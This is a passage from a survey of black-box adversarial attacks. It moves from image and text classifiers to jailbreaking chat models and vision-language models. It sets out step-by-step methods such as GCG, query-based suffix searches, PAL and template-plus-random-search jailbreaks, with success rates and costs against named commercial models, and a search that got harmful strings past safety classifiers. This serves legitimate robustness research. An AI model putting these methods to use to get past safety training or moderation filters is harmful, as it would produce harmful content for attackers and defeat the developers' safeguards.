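Nearly every attack succeeds on undefended networks with generous limits, which makes the attacks hard to compare. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend testing targeted attacks, tighter limits and adversarially trained networks. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on two adversarially trained ResNets with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. RayS and SignFlip succeeded on more than 70% of images, and three attacks built on HopSkipJump's method succeeded on about 40%. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. MCG was again the best score-based attack, and its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on an undefended ResNet-50.

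Most attacks succeeded much less often on the two adversarially trained networks than on the undefended one, so these rates don't show that adversarial training is useless. One of the two was trained to resist changes of only 1 brightness level, while the attacks could change each pixel value by nearly 8.

Newer designs were also harder to attack, even without adversarial training. Most attacks had more trouble with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, than with ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3, a much older network, was about as hard as the newer ones for several attacks, including Sign-OPT and the bandit attack.

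Zheng and colleagues measured difficulty by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. This ratio can mislead because the mean leaves out failures. Suppose the columns for attacks A and B in the example above were one attack's results on two networks. The ratio would be 333 for the first network and 1,696 for the second, so the second would appear five times as hard to attack, even though the attack succeeded on every image there and needed fewer queries for each image than on the first.

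Attacks with full access fooled the newer networks as easily as the older ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of the same family. Transfer between families was uneven, but it was strong between ConvNeXt and Swin, a family of transformers, so a surrogate with a different basic design can still be useful.

### Gains from search and from surrogates

Better search methods have cut the number of queries attackers need, even without a surrogate model. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 197 queries, about a ninth as many as NES, and failed far less often. The two results come from different papers, but the gap is too large for the choice of images to explain.

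The search methods used in label-only attacks have continued to improve since BlackboxBench, which covers attacks published up to 2023. Neither RayS nor the newer ADBA-md uses a surrogate model. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 test on a ResNet-50, also with a limit of 0.05, ADBA-md averaged 686 queries, slightly more than half as many as RayS.

Surrogates can save even more queries, as the hybrid's twentyfold reduction shows, but the saving depends on which surrogates the attacker has. In Suya and colleagues' classification, ODS-RGF is among the attacks whose surrogates were trained on the same kind of data as the target. An attacker facing a commercial service may have no such model. BASES still needed only about three queries on Google Cloud Vision, but it only had to change the top label. Surrogates also stop raising the success rate when the distance limit is very tight. With a limit of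 1 brightness level, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images.

The value of feedback is clearest in targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues report that, within 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded on nearly every image.

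## 2018 to 2026: from images to text

Text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative, give an attacker the same kinds of feedback as image classifiers. But most image attacks depend on small numerical changes to the input, and text doesn't allow such changes.

### Words instead of pixels

Finite differences and NES rely on small changes to the input, such as raising a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51. Text doesn't allow such changes, because a text model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and an attacker can only swap whole words, such as "good" for "decent", or make other discrete edits. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that people may overlook a tiny change to every pixel but can see every changed word.

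The size of a change to text is also hard to measure. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "this was a good movie", where replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning. The table compares this replacement with two others. The third column shows how many letters must be replaced, added or deleted.

| Replacement for "good" | Words changed | Letter edits | Effect on the meaning |
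|---|---|---|---|
| decent | 1 | 6 | Similar |
| bad | 1 | 3 | Reversed |
| food | 1 | 1 | No clear opinion |

Counting words makes all three replacements look equally large, and counting letters makes "decent" look like the largest change. If the classifier labels the sentence containing "bad" as negative, the label is correct and the attack has failed. A negative label would clearly be a mistake only for the sentence containing "decent".

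Attackers therefore usually use word embeddings to choose replacements. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. Ordinary embeddings can place "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar contexts, so many attacks use embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. Some also use a separate network to score the similarity of two sentences. Like L2 distance for images, these measures only approximate human judgements of similarity.

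Text is easier to attack in one respect, because it has far fewer parts than an image. A short review has about 20 words, so measuring the effect of every word takes only about 20 queries. Searching combinations of word changes is harder, because with 50 possible synonyms for each word, a 20-word review has about 10³⁴ versions.

### Genetic word substitution

Alzantot and colleagues searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, much as Xu and colleagues had done with malicious PDF files. The attacker sees the classifier's scores and proceeds as follows:

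1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms. Take its eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted embedding and keep the four that best fit the surrounding text, according to a language model.
2. Query the classifier with each of the four and keep the one that gives the target label the highest score.
3. Repeat this from the original text to make 60 altered versions.
4. Stop if the best version receives the target label. Otherwise keep it and fill the other 59 places with new versions. Make each from two existing ones, favouring those with high scores, by taking every word at random from one or the other and then replacing one more word as in steps 1 and 2.
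5. Return to step 4, for at most 20 generations.

These settings allow about 5,000 queries per text. The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB, cut to 100 words, and 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing an average of 14.7% of the words, and on 70% of the sentence pairs, changing an average of 23%. A version that made one replacement after another, without a population, succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed more words. In one negative review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters" made the classifier return "positive".

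Twenty volunteers labeled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar the altered texts were to the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. That is close to the middle of the scale, so readers could tell that the wording had changed, although Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

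### Ranking words by their effect

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first finds out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the true label's score falls:

importance of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i),

where F is the score of the true label. If the deletion changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score. Suppose a classifier gives "this was a good movie" 0.90 for "positive". Without "good" the score is 0.55, and without "movie" it is 0.86, so the two words have an importance of 0.35 and 0.04. The attack starts with "good" and works down the list:

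1. Collect up to 50 synonyms, and keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original.
2. Query the classifier with each remaining synonym.
3. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the true label's score most and go on to the next word.

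This resembles coordinate descent on images, but needs fewer steps in text, where a few words may express most of the opinion. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model, fine-tuned for each task.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sentence pairs | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
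| AG news items | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The ranking accounts for most of this success. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%. Against an older kind of network on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, about a third of the share that Alzantot and colleagues' attack changed.

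Some of the altered texts were poor. In one, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in another sense. People gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of MR reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs, so some of the classifier's mistakes may have been correct labels for texts whose meaning had changed.

The altered texts also transferred less well than untargeted adversarial images often do. On IMDB, the other models correctly classified 75% to 90% of the texts that had fooled one model. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where accuracy fell to between 49% and 68%.

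### Restoring a heavily changed text

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words this way, because deleting one word rarely changes the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an early solution. The attack replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words, starting with those that make the text most similar to the original, and stops when restoring another would bring back the true label. A genetic search then improves the result. The Boundary Attack similarly starts from an image that is already adversarial and moves it closer to the original.

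Later attacks were designed to restore the text with fewer queries. LeapAttack (2022) is closer to HopSkipJump. It moves the text towards the decision boundary, estimates a gradient in the embedding space, and converts the result back into words. TextHacker (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) records which replacements changed the label and uses that record to estimate each word's importance.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, argue that gradient estimates waste queries in this setting. Their attack recalculates which original word to restore after every restoration, because the best choice depends on the words around it. For each word that it can't restore, it does the following:

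1. Try five random synonyms and keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original without bringing back the true label.
2. Take five synonyms of that word and calculate, on the attacker's own computer, how each would affect the similarity.
3. Average the directions from the chosen word to these five in the embedding space. Give a direction positive weight if it raises the similarity and negative weight if it lowers it.
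4. Choose a synonym that lies in the resulting direction and still gives a wrong label.

HQA-Attack uses the similarity measure to find a direction, so unlike HopSkipJump it needs no queries for that step. It queries the target only to check that the label is still wrong. Against a convolutional text classifier, it reduced the share of words changed from 39% at the random start to 11% in the finished attack on MR reviews, and from 31% to 3% on IMDB.

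Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran LeapAttack on BERT with the same limit of 1,000 queries. Similarity is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Texts | Words changed: LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | Similarity: LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.6% | 11.1% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| AG | 16.1% | 11.0% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Yelp | 9.9% | 6.8% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| IMDB | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Both attacks used the same random start, so both left BERT's accuracy below 3% on all four datasets. HQA-Attack optimises similarity directly, which gives it an advantage in the last two columns.

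In these tests, HQA-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler had, although it used only the classifier's labels and TextFooler used scores. The comparison is uneven because TextFooler stops at its first success and rejects sentences that differ too much from the original, while HQA-Attack continues after success, restoring original words. HQA-Attack also used more queries than TextFooler on short texts. Still, hiding the scores seems to protect text classifiers less than it protects image classifiers, where label-only attacks need far more queries.

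Google's and Alibaba's text services were also vulnerable. On Google's service, with at most 350 queries for each of 100 MR reviews, HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words and LeapAttack changed 10.7%. TextHoaxer, another attack that searches the embedding space, changed 7.2%, almost the same as HQA-Attack, but HQA-Attack's texts were more similar to the originals.

*LimeAttack* (2023) points out that attacks starting from a random text depend on how good that text is. It instead builds its changes from the original text and uses a simple local surrogate to estimate which words matter. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) changes the order of the search and focuses on what it calls pivot words, and *LBA* (2026) samples possible changes to work within low query budgets.

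### Choosing tokens with gradients

An attacker with full access to a text model can calculate its gradients, but can't move a word a small distance along them. HotFlip instead uses the gradient to compare whole replacements. Daniel Lowd, who helped develop HotFlip, had earlier studied attacks on spam filters with Meek.

The method represents each position in the text as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the loss changes by approximately

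∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

Suppose the slopes at one position are −0.5 for "good", −0.3 for "fine" and 0.1 for "decent". Replacing "good" with "fine" should raise the loss by about 0.2, and replacing it with "decent" should raise it by about 0.6. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every token at every position, whereas a query attack would have to test each replacement separately. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the slope stays the same over a full replacement. HotFlip therefore follows several promising sequences of changes at once and recalculates the gradient after each change.

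HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, mainly changes single characters. On AG news items, it fooled a character-based classifier 98% of the time when it could change up to 10% of the characters. The misspellings hardly affected people, whose accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Replacing whole words was much harder. When the researchers allowed only one or two replacements and accepted only close synonyms, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film reviews they tried. Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues allowed more replacements and looser synonyms, which helps explain their much higher success rates.

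Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended HotFlip to look for a short sequence of tokens that causes the same mistake when attached to any text. They started with a repeated common word such as "the" and repeatedly replaced the tokens using the gradient averaged over many texts. The resulting sequence need not make sense or resemble the original text, so the attack doesn't need synonyms.

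Wallace and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29% by placing the same three words before each review. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they optimised single words on two models and tried them on a third. For pairs where one sentence followed from the other, each of the five best words cut the third model's accuracy from 91% to about 1% or less. For contradictions, the best words only reduced it from 85% to between 61% and 71%. They traced this difference to biases in SNLI, where some words occur mostly with one label. Models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, which helps explain why the words worked so well on the third model.

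Triggers also worked on GPT-2, an early model that generates text. A trigger optimised on a small version of GPT-2 also caused a larger version to produce offensive text. The technique is close to GCG, a later jailbreak method that also uses gradients to choose tokens.

### Language models that accept images

By 2023, some language models accepted pictures as well as text. In these models, a vision encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text. An attacker can therefore influence the model's reply by changing pixels.

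*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared the two routes. It first tested two attacks that use gradients to choose tokens, ARCA and GBDA. The attacker controlled 30 tokens of the conversation and tried to make a chatbot output a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2 but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which its developers had trained to avoid such output.

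The researchers then tested whether the attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. They tried huge numbers of token sequences on GPT-2 until they found some that produced a rare next word, then ran the attacks to see if they could produce the same word. Every task therefore had a known solution, but ARCA solved only 11% of them, and only 31% with ten times as many tokens. This made the failures on Vicuna weak evidence of robustness, as is the failure of a gradient attack on an image classifier with masked gradients.

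Images were much easier to attack. The researchers started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent on the pixels to make the model begin its reply with the chosen phrase. This succeeded within 500 steps every time on all four models they tested, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. The attack had full access to the models and effectively no limit on how much it could change the image, although the final changes were small, with mean L2 distances from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed, and the success of GCG later the same year supported this.

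### Turning captions into scores

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) attacked vision-language models without access to their weights, aiming to make a model describe a picture with text they had chosen. In one example, BLIP-2 described a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

The attack begins with a surrogate such as CLIP, a public model that maps images and text into the same vector space. It alters an image so that the surrogate maps it close to the target text, or close to an image generated from that text. Matching the text directly can overfit to the surrogate. Under one version of CLIP, the altered images had an average similarity of 0.57 to the target text, compared with 0.31 for genuine images of what the text describes. Zhao and colleagues thought matching two images might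 be more reliable.

Next, the attacker queries the target, which returns only text. The attacker scores each reply by its similarity s to the target text, using their own text encoder, and estimates a gradient:

ĝ = (1/Nσ) · Σ [s(x + σδₙ) − s(x)] · δₙ,

where the δₙ are N random directions. This works like NES with one-sided differences. Suppose the target text is "a sports car" and the current reply, "a green chair", has a similarity of 0.30. If one noisy copy of the picture gets the reply "a green toy", with a similarity of 0.36, its direction receives a positive weight. When every copy gets the same reply, the estimate is zero, as it is with class labels, but a reply of several words has more ways to change than a label does.

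Zhao and colleagues report that transfer alone often produced the intended descriptions on several open models and adding queries made the attack more effective. The surrogates may have been unusually good, because two of the targets, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, use vision encoders from the CLIP family.

### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, pursued a harder goal by looking for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They also tested whether the image worked on other models. The tests covered more than 40 open models, and another language model rated how harmful and useful the replies were.

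The images always worked on the models they had been optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but hardly ever on others. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, but the resulting image failed on every model outside the group. Images were no more likely to work on another model if it shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model.

Transfer improved only between very similar models. When two models started from the same weights and one received additional training data, the rating on the second model rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect faded as training continued. An image optimised on eight models closely related to the target, which few attackers would have for a commercial model, worked almost as well as a direct attack, except when the target had gone through an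 extra training stage.

These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' because changing a description is a different task from jailbreaking. A picture that the encoder represents as a car may lead many language models to write about a car, while a jailbreak also has to overcome each model's tendency to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that transferable image jailbreaks might still exist. They used only gradients from surrogate models, so their failures are weak evidence about attackers who can query the target and correct the image.

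*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claims that its attacks on frontier models that accept images are highly transferable. This would conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings only if the same images also worked as universal jailbreaks.

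## 2023 to 2026: attacks on language models that return probabilities

A chat model can write any reply, so an attacker seeking a forbidden answer has no single wrong label to aim for. From 2023, most automated attacks instead raised the probability that the reply would begin with a chosen opening, such as an agreement to help. If the model's interface returns log-probabilities, the attacker can measure progress after every change to the input, much as one attacking an image classifier tracks the margin.

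### A chosen opening

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. For an input x and an opening with tokens y₁ to y_H, the attacker minimises

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})].

The assistant from the first section must never name a colour. An attacker wants its answer to a question about the sky to begin with "Blue". They add three words to the question, then replace those words one at a time, keeping a replacement only if it raises the log-probability of "Blue". The numbers are invented.

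| Added words | Log-probability of "Blue" | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp river seven | −2.81 | 6% | Start |
| lamp river chalk | −3.10 | 5% | Reject |
| lamp ocean seven | −2.10 | 12% | Keep |
| paint ocean seven | −1.20 | 30% | Keep |
| paint ocean violin | −1.35 | 26% | Reject |
| paint ocean quick | −0.50 | 61% | Keep |

"Blue" is the most likely first token, with a probability of 61%, so a model that always picks the most likely token will begin with it. To find the probability of the longer opening "Blue is the", the attacker adds the log-probabilities of "is" and "the" to that of "Blue". If "is" has a log-probability of −0.10 and "the" has −0.05, the total is −0.65, or a probability of 52%.

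Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, aimed for the opening of an answer instead of a complete one because a request usually has many suitable answers, and a model that has started to comply tends to continue. They warn against using only the first token, because the added text might then distract the model from the request. In the example, "Blue cheese comes from milk" has the right first word but doesn't answer the question. Their openings therefore repeated the request.

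The target opening is only a proxy for the reply the attacker wants. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 successful jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 and found that only 6 began with the exact words the attack had aimed for. Unlike a negative margin on an image classifier, a likely opening also doesn't guarantee success, so someone has to judge the finished reply.

An attacker can alter a prompt more freely than an image or a film review. No added text makes a forbidden reply acceptable, so the attacker needs no limit on the distance from the original prompt, and the added text can be nonsense.

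### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues' attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), optimises a suffix, a string of tokens placed after the request. It needs full access to a model and works as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens.
2. Use the gradient, as HotFlip does, to list the 256 replacements at each position that should lower the loss most.
3. Pick 512 of these replacements at random and calculate the actual loss for each.
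4. Keep the one with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 steps.

A full GCG run evaluates 256,000 suffixes. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs mainly in that it chooses one position in advance at each step, which made it much less successful at producing exact harmful strings. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with stronger safety training, the rates were 3% and 57%.

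Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix across 25 requests and several open models, to use against closed models. Liu and colleagues had similarly attacked several image networks at once.

The joint suffix, optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes optimised for one request each worked on only 56%. This was surprising, because a suffix that works for many requests should be harder to find than a suffix for one. Sitawarin and colleagues attributed much of the weakness of single-request attacks on this model to a formatting detail. Llama-2 strongly tends to begin its replies with a space, and GCG's target opening had none. Adding the space raised the share of requests for which the model produced the opening from 56% to 76%.

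### How well the suffixes transfer

The next table gives Zou and colleagues' results on 388 requests not used in the optimisation. The surrogates were Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

| Target | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
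| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper reports GPT-4's figure inconsistently, giving 53.6% in the text. The PaLM-2 figures also rest on a lenient standard, because the researchers sampled eight replies per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any one of them complied.

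These rates resemble those of untargeted transfer between image networks, and the goal was similarly loose, since any compliant reply counted. Attacks that aimed for an exact string transferred much worse. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) optimised suffixes on one size of Vicuna and tried them on another, but none produced the intended string, just as targeted adversarial images had failed to transfer between networks.

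Similarity between the surrogate and the target seems to matter here too. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which may explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. Long runs also overfitted the surrogates. The suffixes' success on closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates kept shrinking.

Later tests found less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimisation three times for each group of surrogates and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. The suffixes often raised the share of harmful replies from MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained these three on human or machine preferences between replies, as well as on examples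 of good replies. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have changed its models by then, because Zou and colleagues had told the company about the attack before publishing it.

More recent work also finds that transfer is uneven. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) says that transfer between model families "remains weak". *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, a less strictly trained model, than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2.

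Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count successes. An early method searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also used this method. It can count irrelevant replies as successes, such as "The sky is lovely today" in response to a request to name a colour. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies. The 2025 reappraisal of GCG found that judging a reply by its opening consistently gave higher success rates than having GPT-4o judge its meaning.

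Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, according to *Sockpuppetting* (2026). The 88% is Zou and colleagues' result for a single suffix tested on the same 25 requests used to make it, so it isn't comparable with tests that make a separate suffix for each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also points out that sampling many replies, and counting the attack as a success if any of them complies, raises the rate of any jailbreak. If each reply has a 5% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of 50 complies is 92%.

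### Searching with the target's own probabilities

Only step 2 of GCG needs gradients. An attacker can carry out the other steps on a closed model if it returns log-probabilities, and several experiments suggest that the attack is only slightly less effective without gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues improved GCG and then replaced its gradient-based choices with random ones. After 1,000 steps on Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 94% with gradients and 78% without. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found no significant advantage for GCG over an unguided search with the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates.

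The gradient matters less than it does in attacks on images because, as with HotFlip, it only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. That makes GCG's second stage, which tests actual replacements, more important.

Query attacks on language models borrowed openly from work on images. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) adapted black-box image attacks to search for prompts and added a step that converts each result back into real tokens. Hayase and colleagues started from GCG instead, but used a surrogate to choose queries. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query, runs as follows:

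1. Keep a list of the best suffixes found so far, with the target's loss for each.
2. Take the best one and make thousands of copies, each with one random token replaced.
3. Calculate the surrogate's loss for each copy on the attacker's own computer, and select the few dozen with the lowest loss.
4. Query the target with these and calculate its loss from the log-probabilities it returns.
5. Put any copy that beats the worst suffix on the list in its place, and return to step 2.

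P-RGF divides the work between surrogate and target in a similar way. The surrogate needn't be good enough for a transfer attack. Hayase and colleagues used Mistral 7B as the surrogate when attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Mistral 7B would have been of little use as a direct substitute because it had no safety training, and so no refusals to overcome.

The goal was to make the model output each of 574 exact harmful strings, which is stricter than getting any compliant reply. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The whole experiment cost $80.

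The starting prompt accounted for much of this. It repeated the target string, and because models tend to continue repetitions, 28% of the strings appeared before any search. With random starting prompts, the attack succeeded for only 2 of the first 20 strings. Hayase and colleagues contrast this with image attacks, where the starting perturbation hardly affects the final success rate. The attack succeeded for 97.9% of strings no longer than the 20-token prompt, but rarely for longer ones. When the researchers doubled the prompt's length and the budget, it also succeeded for all 39 longer strings on which it had failed.

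The same paper also describes an attack that closely resembles those on image classifiers. OpenAI's moderation service, a safety classifier, returns a score for each category of harmful text. Hayase and colleagues searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of these scores, without using a surrogate model. With 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, they found a single 20-token suffix that left 99.2% of 554 new strings unflagged. About a third of the full set already went unflagged without a suffix. When they made a separate 20-token suffix for each string, 320 queries per string were enough to get 91% of strings past OpenAI's classifier and 87% past Llama Guard.

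### Why one suffix can take many queries

An image classifier returns all its class scores in one answer, but a language model's interface typically returns probabilities only for the next token. The attacker therefore needs at least one query for each token of the desired opening, and may need two if the interface omits that token's probability. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated that, at two queries per token, 25,000 queries would cover only 21 steps with an 18-token opening and 32 candidate suffixes per step.

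The PAL attack saves queries by dropping weak candidates early. If the attacker wants the reply to open with "Blue is the" and one candidate makes the model begin with "Sorry", the attacker doesn't query the remaining tokens for that candidate, because "is the" matters only after "Blue". PAL also uses a surrogate's gradients to propose replacements, an idea the paper credits to attacks on image classifiers. In one version, the attacker trains the surrogate further on the target's replies, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had done with a classifier's labels.

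The table gives success rates on 50 requests, with at most 25,000 queries each. Two of the researchers judged every reply and counted as successes only those that were clearly harmful and useful to an attacker.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements, no surrogate | 26% | – | – |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL, surrogate trained on replies | 42% | 84% | 74% |

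The surrogate almost doubled the success rate on Llama-2-7B. The extra training changed the results by only two or three requests in either direction, too few to show whether it helped. On GPT-3.5, a successful jailbreak cost between 24 and 88 cents on average, and the median attack on one version took about 1,100 queries without the extra training.

### Random search over a suffix

The simplest of these attacks comes partly from the team behind Square Attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, placed each request in a hand-written template and then searched for a suffix:

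1. Start with a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the log-probability of the chosen first token has risen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Return to step 2, for at most 10,000 iterations, and restart up to ten times if the attack fails.

The text attack uses the same acceptance rule as Square Attack. Its proposals are also similar, since it changes a run of neighbouring tokens where Square Attack changes a square of pixels. However, Square Attack lowers a margin and stops when the label changes, while the text attack raises the probability of a single token and needs a judge to confirm success. The text attack also has no equivalent of the limit ε.

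Using one token requires only one query per suffix, but it carries the risk that Zou and colleagues described. The template reduces that risk by prescribing how the rest of the reply should begin, but doesn't eliminate it. With suffixes of 60 tokens, models often started with the desired token and then answered an unrelated request.

Random search also works less well when the target's scores vary. OpenAI's models returned different log-probabilities for identical queries, even at settings meant to make outputs repeatable. This variation has the same effect as the noise that some defences add to image scores. Random search still worked on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Hayase and colleagues measured the variation for one prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and found a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst suffixes on their list usually differed by at least 3.

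### Template or search

Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 100% success rate on most of the models they tested. Their results for each component show that different parts of the attack were responsible on different models. GPT-4 scored the replies to 50 requests, and only a 10 out of 10 counted as a success. "Reused suffix" means that the search began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

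| Model | Template alone | With search | With search and reused suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The search added nothing on GPT-3.5 Turbo and only five requests on Phi-3-Mini, but every success on the two Llama models required it. The template may still have helped on those models. In the toy example, raising the probability of "Blue" from 6% to 30% leaves the reply a refusal but brings success much closer. The paper reports no search without a template, so the template's contribution on the Llama models can't be determined from its figures. Sitawarin and colleagues' random search without a template reached 26% on Llama-2-7B, about half the rate of the template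 and search together, though with different judges and a longer opening.

GPT-4o refused every request in the standard template, and adding a search made little difference. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding the search and a reused suffix raised this to 100%. The researchers had refined the new template by hand while watching GPT-4o's log-probabilities on one example, so access to probabilities helped with the template as well as the search.

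The result was similar for R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG. GCG succeeded on 6% of requests, and the standard template combined with a search succeeded on 12%. A different template, which contained an example of a compliant answer, succeeded on 90% without a search. Adversarially trained image networks are likewise most robust to the kind of change used in training.

Claude models offer a cleaner comparison because Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers could not search on the target and instead reused a suffix found on GPT-4. With one attempt per request and the rules in the system message, where a developer's instructions normally go, the suffix raised the success rate from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku. On Claude 2.0, the template alone reached 92%, and the suffix did not improve on it. On Claude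 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, the transfer attack always failed. Anthropic's interface also let users write the beginning of the model's reply, so an attacker could supply the chosen opening without any search.

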